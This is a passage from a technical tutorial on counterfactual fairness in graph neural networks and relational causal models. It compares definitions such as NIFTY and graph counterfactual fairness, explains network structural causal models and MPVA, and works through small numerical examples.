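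AGG combines the neighbours' representations, for example by averaging them, and UPD combines the result with the person's own representation. This is called message passing. After one round, Alice's representation depends on her own features and Bob's. After two rounds, it also depends on Carol's, because Bob's representation already depended on Carol's features after the first round.

People often have ties to others in their own group, and Agarwal, Lakkaraju and Zitnik (2021), in *Towards a Unified Framework for Fair and Stable Graph Representation Learning*, warn that message passing then gives members of a group similar representations. Suppose a feature averages 2 in one group and 0 in the other, with independent noise of standard deviation 1, so the group averages are two standard deviations apart. If everyone has 16 neighbours, 12 from their own group, and we replace each person's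 feature with their neighbours' average, the group averages become 1.5 and 0.5. The gap halves, but the standard deviation falls to 1/4. The averages are now four standard deviations apart, which makes it much easier to infer someone's group, even without the column for A.

### Three assumptions that fail

Applying Definition 5 to a table one row at a time relies on three assumptions that may be false for a network.

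- **A person's features depend only on that person's own A.** If discrimination keeps Alice out of work, Bob may hear about fewer vacancies. His features then depend on her attribute as well as his own, so xᵢ = f(Aᵢ, the neighbours' A, Uᵢ). Statisticians call this interference.
- **A affects only the entries in a person's own row.** Group membership can also affect whom people know. In *Learning Fair Node Representations with Graph Counterfactual Fairness*, Ma, Guo and colleagues (2022) give the example of race, which can influence both people's social relations and where they live.
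- **The predictor uses only that person's data.** Message passing combines the data of many people, so Bob's prediction can depend on Alice's A even if her A has no effect on his life.

### Whose attribute changes?

Let Φᵢ(x, a, g) be the representation that the network gives person i when x, a and g are everyone's features, protected attributes and ties. Agarwal and colleagues, whose training method is called NIFTY, flip one person's attribute "while keeping everything else constant". Their definition requires

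Φᵢ(x, a, g) = Φᵢ(x, a*, g) for every person i,

where a* is the same list of attributes as a, but with person i's entry flipped.

Ma and colleagues object that this ignores the neighbours' attributes and also assumes that A affects neither features nor ties. They propose graph counterfactual fairness, which requires

P(Φᵢ(X_{A←a′}, a′, G_{A←a′}) | x, a, g) = P(Φᵢ(X_{A←a″}, a″, G_{A←a″}) | x, a, g)

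for every person i and any two assignments, a′ and a″, of protected attributes to the whole network. Features and ties take the values they would have had under each assignment. If a representation satisfies this condition, so does any prediction based on it. Guo and colleagues also allow the condition to apply directly to the predictions, which is easier to satisfy.

A third approach is to give everyone the same attribute. Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Causally Fair Node Classification on Non-IID Graph Data*, call a classifier fair if

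E[Ŷ | do(A = 1 for everyone)] = E[Ŷ | do(A = 0 for everyone)].

The table compares these definitions with the most direct extension of Definition 5 to a network.

| Definition | Whose A changes | What responds | What must stay the same |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agarwal and colleagues | One person's | Nothing | That person's representation |
| Ma and colleagues | Anyone's, in any combination | Features and ties | The distribution of each person's representation |
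| Dai and colleagues | Everyone's, to one value | Features | The average prediction |
| Definition 5, extended directly | One person's | Features and ties | The distribution of that person's prediction |

Of the three definitions, Ma and colleagues' is the closest to the last row, but none matches it exactly. Agarwal and colleagues change the same person's attribute but hold fixed the things that A causes, which Definition 5 recalculates. Ma and colleagues recalculate them but also change other people's attributes. Their definition is stricter than the direct extension because it requires many comparisons, including the one between the actual network and the same network with only one person's A changed. One can also read it as Definition 5 applied to the network as a single unit, with A as a list of everyone's attributes.

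*Improving Fairness in Graph Neural Networks via Counterfactual Debiasing* (2025) criticises methods that only flip the attribute, because they produce counterfactuals that do not exist. It describes a person's counterfactual as a node with a different attribute but the same label and similar features. But the two nodes usually represent people with different backgrounds, U, like the two applicants who both scored 4.

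### An example with three people

Suppose each person's feature is x = 2A + U, where A is their group and U is a background variable. Alice has A = 1, while Bob and Carol have A = 0. Alice, Bob and Carol have U = 1, 2 and 3, so their features are 3, 2 and 3. Bob's score is the average of his own feature and those of his neighbours, Alice and Carol, which is (3 + 2 + 3)/3 = 8/3. Suppose also that Alice and Bob would know each other whatever their groups, but that Bob and Carol know each other only because they are in the same group.

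| Change | What responds | Bob's score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | | 8/3 |
| Bob's A becomes 1 | Nothing | 8/3 |
| Bob's A becomes 1 | His feature | 10/3 |
| Bob's A becomes 1 | His feature and his tie to Carol | 3.5 |
| Everyone's A becomes 0 | Features | 2 |
| Everyone's A becomes 1 | Features | 4 |

The score passes the test in the second row because it doesn't use the column for A. For networks without that column, Agarwal and colleagues' definition amounts to fairness through unawareness.

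The definition can also reject a better score. Suppose an analyst subtracts 2A from each feature, which leaves U, and then averages the results. Bob's score becomes (1 + 2 + 3)/3 = 2. If his A changes to 1 and his feature stays at 2, the analyst subtracts 2 from it and the score falls to 4/3. Because of this change, the definition rejects the score even though it removes the effect of A, while accepting the score that contains that effect.

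The corrected score is still unfair if ties respond to A. If Bob belonged to the other group, he would not know Carol, and his score would be (1 + 2)/2 = 1.5. The tie to Carol is a descendant of A, so Lemma 1 does not cover a score that uses it, even if every number in the average is a background variable. Bob's own U would be a fair score under all the definitions in which features respond.

### Changing everyone at once

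Giving everyone the same attribute can hide unfairness between people. Suppose an employer scores each worker by how far the worker's feature is above or below their neighbours' average. Bob's score is 2 − 3 = −1. It would be 2 − 2 = 0 if everyone had A = 0, and 4 − 4 = 0 if everyone had A = 1. Alice's and Carol's scores are also the same in both worlds, so the scores satisfy Dai and colleagues' definition. But if only Bob's A changed to 1 and his ties stayed the same, his score would rise from −1 to 1. Bob's group puts him at a disadvantage compared with Alice, and that disadvantage disappears when everyone belongs to the same group.

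The opposite can happen when a score averages over many people, because each person's own attribute has little influence. With the original averaging score, changing the A of someone with 34 neighbours would change their score by only 2/35, or about 0.06, if the ties stayed the same. Changing everyone's A would change it by 2. A test that changes one person at a time could therefore find almost no unfairness in a score that differs greatly between groups whose members mostly know each other.

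Dai and colleagues found a similar difference in two partly artificial data sets based on credit records. They trained an ordinary graph neural network and measured how much A affected the rate of favourable predictions. An analysis that treated people as separate rows estimated effects of 3 and 5 percentage points. When they changed everyone's attribute in the true causal model, the effects were 20 and 69 points. They then trained networks to satisfy the row-by-row criterion. This reduced the row-by-row estimates to below 1 point, but the true effects were still 19 and 70 points.

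These figures are averages, so gains for some people can cancel losses for others, as in the XOR model. Changing everyone also strengthens the constructivist objection, because society no longer stays the same. If everyone were a man, it would be much less clear what being a man meant, or why an employer would treat men differently from anyone else.

### Too many assignments to check

Under Ma and colleagues' definition, a network of n people has 2ⁿ possible assignments of a yes-or-no attribute, so Alice, Bob and Carol have eight. With the original averaging score and ties that respond to A, Bob's score ranges from 1.5 to 4. The minimum occurs when only Carol has A = 1, because Bob then loses his tie to her and his average includes only the two lowest features. Someone who checked only the assignments in which everyone has the same value of A would find scores of 2 and 4 and miss the minimum.

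Ma and colleagues tested their method on a credit data set with 30,000 people, for which the number of possible assignments of A has more than 9,000 digits. They approximated the comparison by setting A to 1 for none, half or all of the people, choosing the half at random. Random choice rarely produces unusual neighbourhoods. For a person with 34 neighbours, the average in their data on criminal defendants, the chance that all the neighbours belong to the other group is about 1 in 17 billion. But an auditor may be worried about just such a person, someone who is the only member of a minority among their contacts.

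Changing one person's attribute at a time requires only n comparisons for n people, but it can miss effects that appear only when several people's attributes change together. Suppose a score gains a point only if Bob and Carol both have A = 1, and in the actual network neither does. Changing either one alone leaves the score the same, but changing both raises it. Single changes are enough if each person's attribute adds a separate amount to the score, but they can fail if the effects interact, which is likely when ties depend on whether two people belong to the same group.

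Ma and colleagues also reduce the problem by considering only the 20 people who matter most to each prediction, including the person it concerns. This still leaves about a million assignments per person, and it assumes that people outside the set have little influence.

### Is it unfair to depend on a neighbour's attribute?

Ma and colleagues think that a bank acts unfairly if its decision on a loan depends on the race of the applicant's close contacts. This is persuasive. Suppose a lender rejects a white applicant because most of her neighbours are Black. The lender would also have rejected her if she had been Black and lived in the same place, so her own race makes no difference. The decision therefore satisfies the direct extension of Definition 5 but violates graph counterfactual fairness.

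The direct extension detects some of these effects if segregation determines where people live, because changing a Black applicant's race would then change the applicant's neighbourhood and therefore the neighbours whose data the lender uses. The extension counts a neighbour's influence as unfair only if the applicant's own A causes them to have that neighbour or to be affected in that way.

The proposers of the 2017 criterion ran into this limit when they considered interference themselves. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2018), in *Causal Interventions for Fairness*, imagine a city that can give one of two people a subsidy to move to a neighbourhood with good transport. Person 1 belongs to a minority and person 2 to the majority. Let Zᵢ be 1 if person i gets the subsidy, and let Mᵢ be 1 if person i belongs to the majority. Income over ten years, in thousands of dollars, is

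Yᵢ = Xᵢ + 100Zᵢ + 50ZᵢMᵢ − 10(1 − Zᵢ) Σⱼ ZⱼMⱼ + Uᵢ,

where X is professional qualifications. The subsidy is worth 150 to person 2 but only 100 to person 1. The last term represents harm to people who stay behind. When majority residents move away, property prices fall and the neighbourhood decays. If person 2 gets the subsidy, person 1 loses 10. Total income still rises by 140, compared with 100 if person 1 gets it, so a city that wants to maximise the total will choose person 2.

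One approach to making such decisions fairer limits how much anyone may gain from belonging to their own group. Person 2 gains 50 from belonging to the majority, so a limit of 50 or less rules out giving person 2 the subsidy. But the limit does not count person 1's loss, because person 1 would lose the same 10 even as a member of the majority. Person 1 would avoid the loss only if person 2 belonged to the minority, so a definition that changes both people's attributes would count it.

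In other cases it seems right to use a neighbour's attribute. If age is the protected attribute, a clinic that vaccinates people early because they live with someone over 80 violates graph counterfactual fairness, since its decision depends on another person's age. But the clinic has a good reason to do this, and it treats a 30-year-old carer and a 50-year-old carer the same. Requiring closure under ancestral relationships does not settle such cases, because a housemate's age does not cause anyone else's age.

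Extending path-dependent fairness to networks could deal with this. The clinic would state that a housemate's age is allowed to affect vaccination through the risk of infection, and would hold that risk at its actual value when ages change. Someone would then have to decide which effects are acceptable between people, as well as within one person's life.

### Predicting ties

Some systems predict the ties themselves, for example to suggest new contacts on a social network. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness in Graph Mining*, describe several fairness criteria for this task, which extend demographic parity and equality of opportunity to pairs of people. The simplest requires

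P(predicted tie | Aᵢ = Aⱼ) = P(predicted tie | Aᵢ ≠ Aⱼ).

Requiring the same rate of suggested ties within groups as between them is quite a weak condition. Suppose two groups are equally large, and a system suggests ties for 40% of the pairs within the first group, none of the pairs within the second and 20% of the mixed pairs. The rate is 20% both within and between groups, although the system never suggests ties between members of the second group. A stricter version, which this system fails, requires the same rate for every combination of groups. The version based on equality of opportunity compares rates only among pairs who really have a tie.

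Unlike these criteria, a counterfactual criterion would require the prediction for Bob and Carol to be the same under all four combinations of their attributes. Ma and colleagues' approach would also require it to be the same whatever attributes everyone else had. If Bob and Carol know each other only because they belong to the same group, a system that correctly predicts their tie would be unfair, just as a perfect prediction of arrests was unfair in the policing example.

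### Knowledge graphs

A knowledge graph is a network of facts, such as "this person has the profession of banker". Systems that fill in missing facts represent each person, profession and relation by a list of numbers, called an embedding, and use the embeddings to score how likely a fact is to be true. In *Measuring social bias in knowledge graph embeddings*, Fisher, Palfrey and colleagues (2019) studied how gender affects these scores. They first compared the embeddings of Barack and Michelle Obama, but the results depended too much on other facts about the two. For example, "military commander" ranked among the most female professions, although the data contained 1,077 male commanders and no female ones.

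Another approach is to change each person's embedding slightly so that "male" scores higher and "female" lower, measure how the score for each profession changes, and average the changes over everyone in the data. In Wikidata, a large public knowledge graph, shifting the embeddings towards "male" raised the scores for banker and engineer, while shifting them towards "female" raised those for nurse and homekeeper.

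This test contains no causal model, although it resembles a counterfactual about each person. With the simplest scoring method, its result is also the same for every person. That method scores a fact as (e + r)·p, where e, r and p are the embeddings of the person, the relation and the profession. The shift adds α(m − f) to e, where m and f are the embeddings of "male" and "female" and α is a small number. The score therefore changes by α(m − f)·p, which doesn't depend on e. The result describes how the system associates a profession with gender, not what would have happened to a person if they had been born a different sex.

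### Recommendations

A recommender system for films can treat its data as a network with ties between users and the films they have watched. It recommends films to one user partly on the basis of what similar users watched. Li, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Personalized Counterfactual Fairness in Recommendation*, call such a system counterfactually fair if

P(L_{A←a} | X = x, A = a) = P(L_{A←a′} | X = x, A = a)

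for every list L of recommended items and every a′. As in the 2017 criterion, only this user's attributes change. Leaving A out of the data is not enough to satisfy the condition, because a user's viewing history can depend on A.

X has a narrower meaning here than in Definition 5, although the formulas look alike. It includes only features that A does not cause, so it leaves out the viewing history, which is most of the system's information about a user. Without that evidence, the condition compares averages over all users who share the same X and A. Suppose a system recommends one of two films, each to half of these users, and changing A would switch each user's film. The distribution of recommendations would stay the same, so the system would satisfy the condition even though every user's recommendation depends on A.

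Li and colleagues let each user choose which attributes to protect, so one user might exclude gender and another age. This leaves the moral choice to the person it affects, but that person can only choose whole attributes. *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness for Recommender Systems* (2023) argues that most of these attributes can also influence people's interests in fair ways, and proposes removing only the unfair influences. *A Survey on Causal Inference for Recommendation* (2023) gives the example of race influencing cultural preferences. For instance, a user might welcome films in a language spoken at home but not want the same information to affect which job advertisements appear. Most path-specific methods need a causal model that identifies the fair and unfair influences in advance, and data on the factors that carry them.

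## Causal models for networks and databases

Any definition of fairness in which features respond to A needs a causal model to specify how they respond. The models described so far have one equation for each column of a table, such as X = f(A, U), and apply it to each row separately. In a network, one person's features may depend on the attributes of two people and another's on the attributes of thirty, so a single equation of this kind does not fit both people.

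Suppose people live in households of two or four and have ties to everyone they live with. Each extra household member adds $1,000 to a person's debt. So does each member, including the person, who belongs to a group that faces discrimination (A = 1). In thousands of dollars,

xᵢ = dᵢ + Aᵢ + Σⱼ Aⱼ + Uᵢ,

where dᵢ is the number of people that person i lives with, the sum covers those people, and Uᵢ averages zero. Changing everyone's A from 0 to 1 adds 2 to a person's debt in a small household and 4 in a large one. If half of all people live in each kind, the average effect is 3.

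An analyst who treats people as separate rows might assume that nothing causes both A and debt, apply Rule 2 of do-calculus, and take the difference between the groups' average debts as the effect. This estimate depends on who lives with whom. Suppose each household contains only one group, and A = 1 for a quarter of the people in small households and three quarters of those in large ones. People with A = 1 owe 6 on average and people with A = 0 owe 1.5, so the analyst's estimate is 4.5. If instead A is equally common in both kinds of household and people choose housemates at random, the estimate is only 1, because the two groups have similar housemates. In both cases, the effect of changing everyone's A while keeping the households fixed is 3.

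### Interference

*Causal Inference Under Network Interference* (Bhadra and Schweinberger, 2025) reviews the work of statisticians, who studied this problem before fairness researchers did. The classic theory assumes that treating one person never affects another's outcome, so each person has two potential outcomes, one with the treatment and one without. If anyone may affect anyone else, each person has a potential outcome for every way of assigning the treatment across the network. Nobody can estimate that many, so researchers usually assume an exposure mapping, which reduces other people's treatments to a summary such as the share of treated neighbours.

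Bhadra and Schweinberger distinguish spillover, in which one person's treatment directly affects another's outcome, from contagion, in which one person's outcome affects another's. Suppose discrimination raises Alice's debt by 1, and Alice's and Bob's debts each rise by half of any increase in the other. Alice's debt then rises by 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 + …, or 4/3 in total, and Bob's by 2/3. Data from a single point in time cannot show that contagion caused a correlation between friends' debts, because a hidden common cause would produce the same correlation. In *Causal Diagrams for Interference*, Ogburn and VanderWeele (2014) add allocational interference, in which a treatment places people in groups whose members then affect one another. Race can have this effect if it influences where people live.

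Recent methods still rely on assumptions that limit interference. *Fill-Distance-Guided Active Learning for Causal Function Recovery under Network Interference* (2026) assumes that separate networks do not affect one another and that people in all of them respond to exposure in the same way, which lets an analyst pool the data. *COPF* (2026), a framework for counterfactual fairness in networks that change over time, assumes that influence spreads only a limited number of steps and lasts a limited number of rounds. Even with these assumptions, it estimates only the effect of a case's own exposure, not the effect of changing several exposures together.

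### The network structural causal model

Dai and colleagues build interference into the causal model itself. Their network structural causal model has four components:

1. a network, G, of people and their ties
2. background variables, U, with a separate set of values for each person
3. observed variables, V, such as A and X, also with values for each person
4. equations, F, which give each person's variables in terms of that person's own causes and background and the same causes for everyone within k steps.

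If A is the only recorded cause of X, the equation is

xᵢ = f(Aᵢ, {Aⱼ : j is within k steps of i}, Uᵢ).

Although everyone shares the function f, its effect depends on the shape of each person's neighbourhood, as the household example shows. Dai and colleagues therefore give each person a colour, C, that describes this shape. The colours come from the Weisfeiler–Lehman test, a standard procedure for comparing networks. Everyone starts with the same colour. In each round, two people keep matching colours only if they have the same number of neighbours of each colour. If Alice knows Bob, Bob knows Carol and Carol knows Dan, then Alice and Dan end up with one colour and Bob and Carol with another. The colours do not depend on anyone's A.

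Decomposability, the first of two conditions, requires the equation for X to split into two steps:

mᵢ = g(aᵢ, cᵢ), xᵢ = h(mᵢ, Uᵢ).

Here aᵢ lists the attributes of person i and everyone within reach, cᵢ is the person's colour, and mᵢ summarises what reaches the person through the network. In the household example, m is everything in the equation except U, so x = m + U. Two people with the same m and U have the same features, even if their neighbourhoods differ.

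This condition rules out some plausible kinds of influence. Three mutual friends and six people whose ties form a ring all get the same colour, because each person has two ties. A person's features therefore cannot depend on whether their friends know each other, although a close-knit group may help its members through a bad month better than scattered friends can.

The theory also has a gap. Dai and colleagues state that two people with the same colour and the same collection of attributes must have the same m, but the collection does not record which neighbour has which attribute, and a friend with A = 1 may matter more than a friend of a friend with A = 1. The gap is harmless for the only intervention they consider, which gives everyone the same value of A.

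The second condition, Graph Independence, requires the background variable U to be independent of colour. It fails if sociable people make more friends and sociability also affects their income directly.

### Adjusting for the shape of the neighbourhood

Under these two conditions, an analyst can adjust for colour in the same way as for family wealth in the tutoring example. Let do(a) mean setting everyone's A to a. Changing A does not change anyone's colour in this model, so P(c | do(a)) = P(c) by Rule 3. Among people of the same colour, nothing else connects A to the features, so Rule 2 allows the analyst to replace do(a) with an observation. The result is

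P(x | do(a)) = Σ_c P(x | a, c) P(c),

where observing a means that the person and everyone within reach have that value of A.

In the household example, colour is the same as household size. When each household contains only one group, the average debt in small households is 1 for A = 0 and 3 for A = 1, and in large households it is 3 for A = 0 and 7 for A = 1. Setting everyone's A to 1 gives an average of (3 + 7)/2 = 5, and setting it to 0 gives (1 + 3)/2 = 2. The difference is 3, which is correct.

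The formula needs people of every colour whose whole neighbourhood has A = 1, and others whose whole neighbourhood has A = 0. These people may not exist in a mixed network, because random mixing almost never gives someone with many ties a uniform neighbourhood. Decomposability helps because people with different colours can have the same m. For example, m is 3 both in a small household with A = 1 and in a large one with A = 0, so an analyst can use both households to learn how features depend on m. The analyst must still work out m for neighbourhoods that never occur in the data.

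The step that uses Rule 3 assumes, as Dai and colleagues state, that A does not affect ties. If people with A = 1 end up in large households because landlords discriminate against them, household size is a consequence of A. Changing everyone's A would then change household sizes too, and the total effect would be the 4.5 that the row-by-row analyst found. Adjusting for colour would leave out a third of that effect.

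### When Graph Independence fails

Suppose a hidden cause H₁ affects both A and colour (C), and another, H₂, affects both colour and features (X). A includes the neighbours' attributes, so H₁ could be the region where someone grew up. If the analyst ignores colour, the path A ← H₁ → C → X remains open. Adjusting for colour blocks that path but opens A ← H₁ → C ← H₂ → X, because two arrows meet at C. Dai and colleagues use a general test for causal graphs to show that no other formula works either.

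Two small models make the problem concrete. To keep them simple, ignore the neighbours' attributes. Let H₁ be 1 for 30% of people, let H₂ be a fair coin, and suppose there are only two colours. In both models,

A = H₁, C = H₁ XOR H₂.

In the first model, X = A. In the second, X = C XOR H₂, which always equals H₁ and therefore matches A in every record. The models produce identical data. But if A were set to 1 for everyone, X would become 1 for everyone in the first model and stay at 1 for only 30% of people in the second, where A has no effect on X.

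This result requires both hidden causes. If colour itself caused A, with no H₁, adjusting for colour would still give the right answer. *Bayesian Estimation of Causal Effects Using Proxies of a Latent Interference Network* (2025) uses a similar restriction, allowing hidden variables to affect both the network and the outcomes, but not the treatment directly.

Graph Independence is hard to defend for real data. Dai and colleagues created the ties in their credit network by linking people with similar payment records, and argue that the condition holds because they used separate features for the ties. Using separate features does not guarantee the condition, because a careful borrower's habits could affect both the payment records and the other features. Those habits would then be a hidden common cause of the ties and the features. Their simulated violation of the conditions does not resolve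 this problem, because it multiplies m by U, which the function h already permits.

### Estimating the effect with MPVA

A large network can contain so many colours that few people share any one of them. Dai and colleagues therefore train neural networks to estimate m instead of adjusting for colour directly. They call this method the Message Passing Variational Autoencoder for Causal Inference (MPVA).

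1. **Learn what the network contributes.** A message-passing network combines each person's A with their neighbours' and produces an estimate of m. A second neural network predicts the person's features from this estimate and any other recorded causes, Z, such as age. The two train together on the recorded features, so nobody needs to observe m.
2. **Learn what is left.** With the first two networks frozen, an autoencoder learns to compress each person's features, given m and Z, into a code v, and to rebuild the features from v, m and Z. The code plays the part of U.
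3. **Compute features under an intervention.** The program infers each person's v from the actual data, sets everyone's A to the same value, recomputes m, and rebuilds the features from the new m and the old v. These are the steps of abduction, action and prediction.
4. **Penalise the classifier.** The program does this for A = 1 and A = 0 and passes both sets of features to the classifier. It adds the difference between the two rates of favourable predictions, multiplied by a weight λ, to the training loss.

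For someone with a debt of 8 in a household of four where everyone has A = 1, an ideal MPVA would infer m = 7 and v = 1. If everyone's A were set to 0, m would be 3 and the debt would be 4.

The designer must choose the number of rounds of message passing. In a simulation, the estimates were best when this number matched the distance that influence travelled, which a designer would not normally know. Dai and colleagues print the penalty as a signed difference. Minimising that would reward a classifier for favouring the other group, so the program should use the absolute value of the difference.

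MPVA rebuilds features for each person, but the theory covers only the distribution of features across the population. As with the two earlier coin models, that distribution does not determine individuals' counterfactuals, and the autoencoder could learn either model. The penalty is also an average, so it is a weaker requirement than individual counterfactual fairness. A classifier could have a penalty of zero and still violate Definition 5 for every person in the network.

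### One equation for each type of attribute

The networks so far contain only people and one kind of tie, but a bank's database contains several kinds of object in separate tables, linked by different relations. *Causal Relational Learning* (Salimi, Parikh and colleagues, 2020) introduced a language for writing causal assumptions about such data. One example rule is that the prestige of an author's institution affects the review scores of their papers. A program applies this rule to a list of papers and authors to produce a causal graph, in which each paper's score has one incoming arrow per author. All the scores share one equation, which uses a summary such as the authors' average prestige because the number of authors varies. An analyst can then study the effect of an author's own prestige separately from the effect of their co-authors' prestige.

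Ejaz and Bareinboim (2026), in *Relational Structural Causal Models*, object that this language states which attributes affect which but does not define the equations, so it does not define counterfactuals. Definition 5 therefore cannot be written in it. Their models separate what all databases of a certain kind share from the contents of a particular database.

- The **schema** lists the types of object, the types of relation and the attributes that each type has. For traffic, the objects are signals, pedestrians and cars. A signal can control a car or a pedestrian, and a pedestrian can be in a car's path.
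- The **skeleton** lists the actual objects and relations in one scene, such as one signal, two pedestrians and two cars.
- Each **attribute type** has one equation, which every object of that type shares. A car brakes if any signal that controls it shows "walk" or any pedestrian in its path is crossing, except that a random error reverses the result 20% of the time.

Combining the equations with a skeleton is called grounding. The program writes one copy of the braking equation for each car and fills in the signals and pedestrians that affect that car. This gives an ordinary structural causal model with a separate variable for each attribute of each object, so interventions and counterfactuals have their usual meanings. The grounded model must have no cycles, so it can't represent the contagion between Alice and Bob unless it has separate variables for their debts at successive times.

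A model that ignores relations can get one comparison right and still give wrong answers to other questions. Ejaz and Bareinboim describe 100 students in 50 pairs of friends. Tutoring raises a student's chance of good grades from 30% to 70%, but only if the student's friend gets tutoring too. An ordinary model in which only a student's own tutoring matters can also predict 70% if everyone gets tutoring and 30% if nobody does. But if the school tutors one student in each pair, this model predicts that 50% will get good grades, when the correct figure is 30%. Comparing everyone with no one, as Dai and colleagues do, would not distinguish the two models.

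### Two impossibility theorems

Ejaz and Bareinboim proved that shared equations are not enough to transfer knowledge from one skeleton to another. For any relational model, any finite list of skeletons and any new skeleton that differs from all of them, a second model exists that predicts the same observations for every skeleton on the list but different observations for the new one, even without any intervention.

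Their example uses a traffic scene in which no car has more than one signal. Under the true model, a car responds if one signal OR another shows "walk". A rival model replaces OR with XOR, so two "walk" signals cancel out. The models agree about every car with one signal or none, so no amount of data from the original scene could show which is right. They disagree about a new scene in which two signals control a car, both show "walk" and no pedestrian is crossing. The car brakes with probability 0.8 under the first model and 0.2 under the second.

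The second theorem concerns a single skeleton. If some type of object has at least two recorded attributes, say B₁ and B₂, there is a rival model that matches all the observations but predicts a different result for some intervention. In the rival model, the equation for B₂ also takes B₁ and all of B₁'s causes as inputs. If B₁ has the value its own equation would produce, B₂ follows its original equation, and otherwise it follows a different rule. Without interventions B₁ always has that value, so the different rule never affects the data.

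A causal graph can rule out many such rival models. For example, if the designer knows that signals combine through OR, cars with one signal are enough to predict the behaviour of a car with two. But this assumes how signals combine, which is what the two models disagreed about. In simulations where Ejaz and Bareinboim did not supply the rule, neural networks trained on the first scene did badly on a car with two signals. Adding data from another scene restored their accuracy.

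Relational data also do not remove the need for strong assumptions about equations when applying Definition 5. Ejaz and Bareinboim proved that if a question concerns only one object's own attributes, and ordinary data about such objects would not determine the answer, then data from any number of skeletons will not determine it either. One such question is what an applicant's exam score would have been in another group, if the only evidence is the applicant's own record. A bank that collected information about more households would still need those assumptions to answer it.

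### The criterion in a lending database

Ejaz and Bareinboim do not apply their models to lending, so the following database is an invented illustration. The schema has three types of object: people, households and loans. People belong to households and apply for loans. The attributes and their equations are

- a person's group, A, which nothing in the model causes
- a person's income in thousands of dollars, X = 50 − 10A + U
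- a household's income, H, which is the sum of its members' incomes
- a loan's score, Ŷ, which is the income of the applicant's household.

In the skeleton, Nadia and Omar live together and Priya lives alone. Nadia applies for loan 1 and Priya for loan 2. Grounding gives these equations for loan 1:

X_Nadia = 50 − 10A_Nadia + U_Nadia

X_Omar = 50 − 10A_Omar + U_Omar

Ŷ₁ = H₁ = X_Nadia + X_Omar.

Let D be everything recorded in the database. If A = a for Nadia, the score for loan 1 is counterfactually fair to her if

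P(Ŷ₁_{A_Nadia←a}(U) = y | D) = P(Ŷ₁_{A_Nadia←a′}(U) = y | D)

for every y and a′. Now U contains everyone's background variables, and D may include evidence about Nadia from other people's records.

Suppose Nadia has A = 1 and earns 45, while Omar has A = 0 and earns 48. Abduction gives U_Nadia = 5 and U_Omar = −2. The score X_Nadia + X_Omar is 93, but it would have been 103 had Nadia belonged to the other group, so it is unfair. The score U_Nadia + X_Omar is 53 whichever group Nadia belongs to, so it satisfies the criterion, but it would fall to 43 if Omar's group changed. To prevent this too, a lender could use U_Nadia + U_Omar, which is 3 whichever groups they belong to.

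If Nadia and Omar apply for the loan together, the criterion also has to specify whether to change her group, his, or both, a choice that is not visible in a table with one row per applicant. The predictor U_Nadia + X_Omar would then be fair to one applicant but not to the other.

The first impossibility theorem applies here too. A lender with data only on people who live alone cannot tell whether a household's resources equal the sum of its members' incomes or the highest one. For Nadia and Omar, using the sum gives a score of 93, which would have been 103 had Nadia belonged to the other group. Using the highest income gives 48, which would have been 55. The lender therefore cannot determine the score or the size of the unfairness from these data.

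### Can relations respond to A?

Ejaz and Bareinboim take the skeleton as given and allow interventions only on attributes. When Nadia's group changes, her income changes but she still lives with Omar. In reality she might not, if group membership affects whom people meet or which landlords accept them. Suppose that in the other group Nadia would have lived with Quentin, who has A = 0 and earns 70. Household income would then be 125 instead of 103. Even adding up the household's background variables would then be unfair, as with Bob's corrected score in the three-person network.

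The framework allows a partial workaround, because relations can have their own attributes. A designer could list every possible pairing of a person with a household and give each pairing an attribute that is 1 if the person lives there and 0 otherwise. The equation for this attribute could include A, so an intervention on A could move Nadia to another household. But the number of pairings grows quickly. A friendship network of 30,000 people has about 450 million possible ties. The equations would also have to ensure that each person lives in exactly one household, which is awkward when every pairing has its own equation.

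Objects still cannot appear or disappear. If Nadia needed the loan only because discrimination had lowered her income, she might not have applied in the counterfactual world, leaving no score to compare. Ma and colleagues' graph counterfactual fairness requires both features and ties to respond to A, but neither Dai and colleagues nor Ejaz and Bareinboim give conditions under which data would determine how ties respond.

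## Training fair models on networks

Most researchers who train models on networks have gone ahead without knowing when data can determine how features and ties respond to A. They give each person a stand-in for that person's counterfactual, then train a graph neural network to treat the two alike. If zᵢ is the representation of person i and z̃ᵢ is the representation of the stand-in, the training loss usually has the form

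prediction error + λ × average of d(zᵢ, z̃ᵢ),

where d measures how far apart two representations are, and λ is the weight the designer gives to fairness. One network, with one set of weights, produces both representations, an arrangement known as a Siamese network. If zᵢ and z̃ᵢ are identical, any classifier that uses only the representation makes the same prediction for both. The loss has to include the prediction error, since otherwise the network could remove every difference by giving everyone the same representation.

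The methods differ mainly in where they get a substitute for a person's counterfactual. In the earlier three-person network, Bob has A = 0 and U = 2, so his feature is 2A + U = 2, and he knows Alice and Carol. If he had been in the other group (A = 1), his feature would have been 4, and he would not have known Carol. The table shows what each kind of method would use in place of that counterfactual.

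| Method | Stand-in for Bob |
| --- | --- |
| Flipping | Bob with A = 1, a feature of 2 and ties to Alice and Carol |
| Generating | Bob with A = 1 and whatever feature and ties a trained model produces, ideally a feature of 4 and a tie to Alice only |
| Searching | A real person with A = 1 whose record resembles Bob's, such as someone with a feature of 2 and therefore U = 0 |

### Flipping the attribute

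NIFTY, which Agarwal and colleagues introduced in 2021, aims at stability as well as fairness. A stable network does not change a person's representation much when the data contain small random errors. During training, NIFTY alters the network in three ways:

1. It adds random noise to some of each person's features, but not to A.
2. It switches people's A from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0 and leaves everything else alone.
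3. It deletes a small random share of the ties.

Switching A is meant to make the representations fair, and the noise and deletions are meant to make them stable. The similarity loss for person i is

½ D(t(zᵢ), z̃ᵢ) + ½ D(t(z̃ᵢ), zᵢ),

where D is the cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two lists of numbers but not on their lengths. The function t is a small extra layer that tries to turn one representation into the other. In each half of the formula, training treats the representation outside t as fixed and adjusts only the other one. This device helps to keep the network from giving everyone the same representation. In the experiments, the similarity loss had a weight of 0.6 and the classification error a weight of 0.4.

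NIFTY also changes the network itself. A typical layer computes

hᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ = σ(W_a hᵢ⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ + W_n Σⱼ hⱼ⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾),

where W_a contains the weights for the person's own representation, W_n contains those for the sum of the neighbours' representations, and σ is a simple function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. NIFTY divides W_a by its spectral norm, the largest factor by which it can lengthen a list of numbers. Agarwal and colleagues argue that switching a person's A can then move that person's final representation by at most the product of these norms over all the layers, which is 1 after the division.

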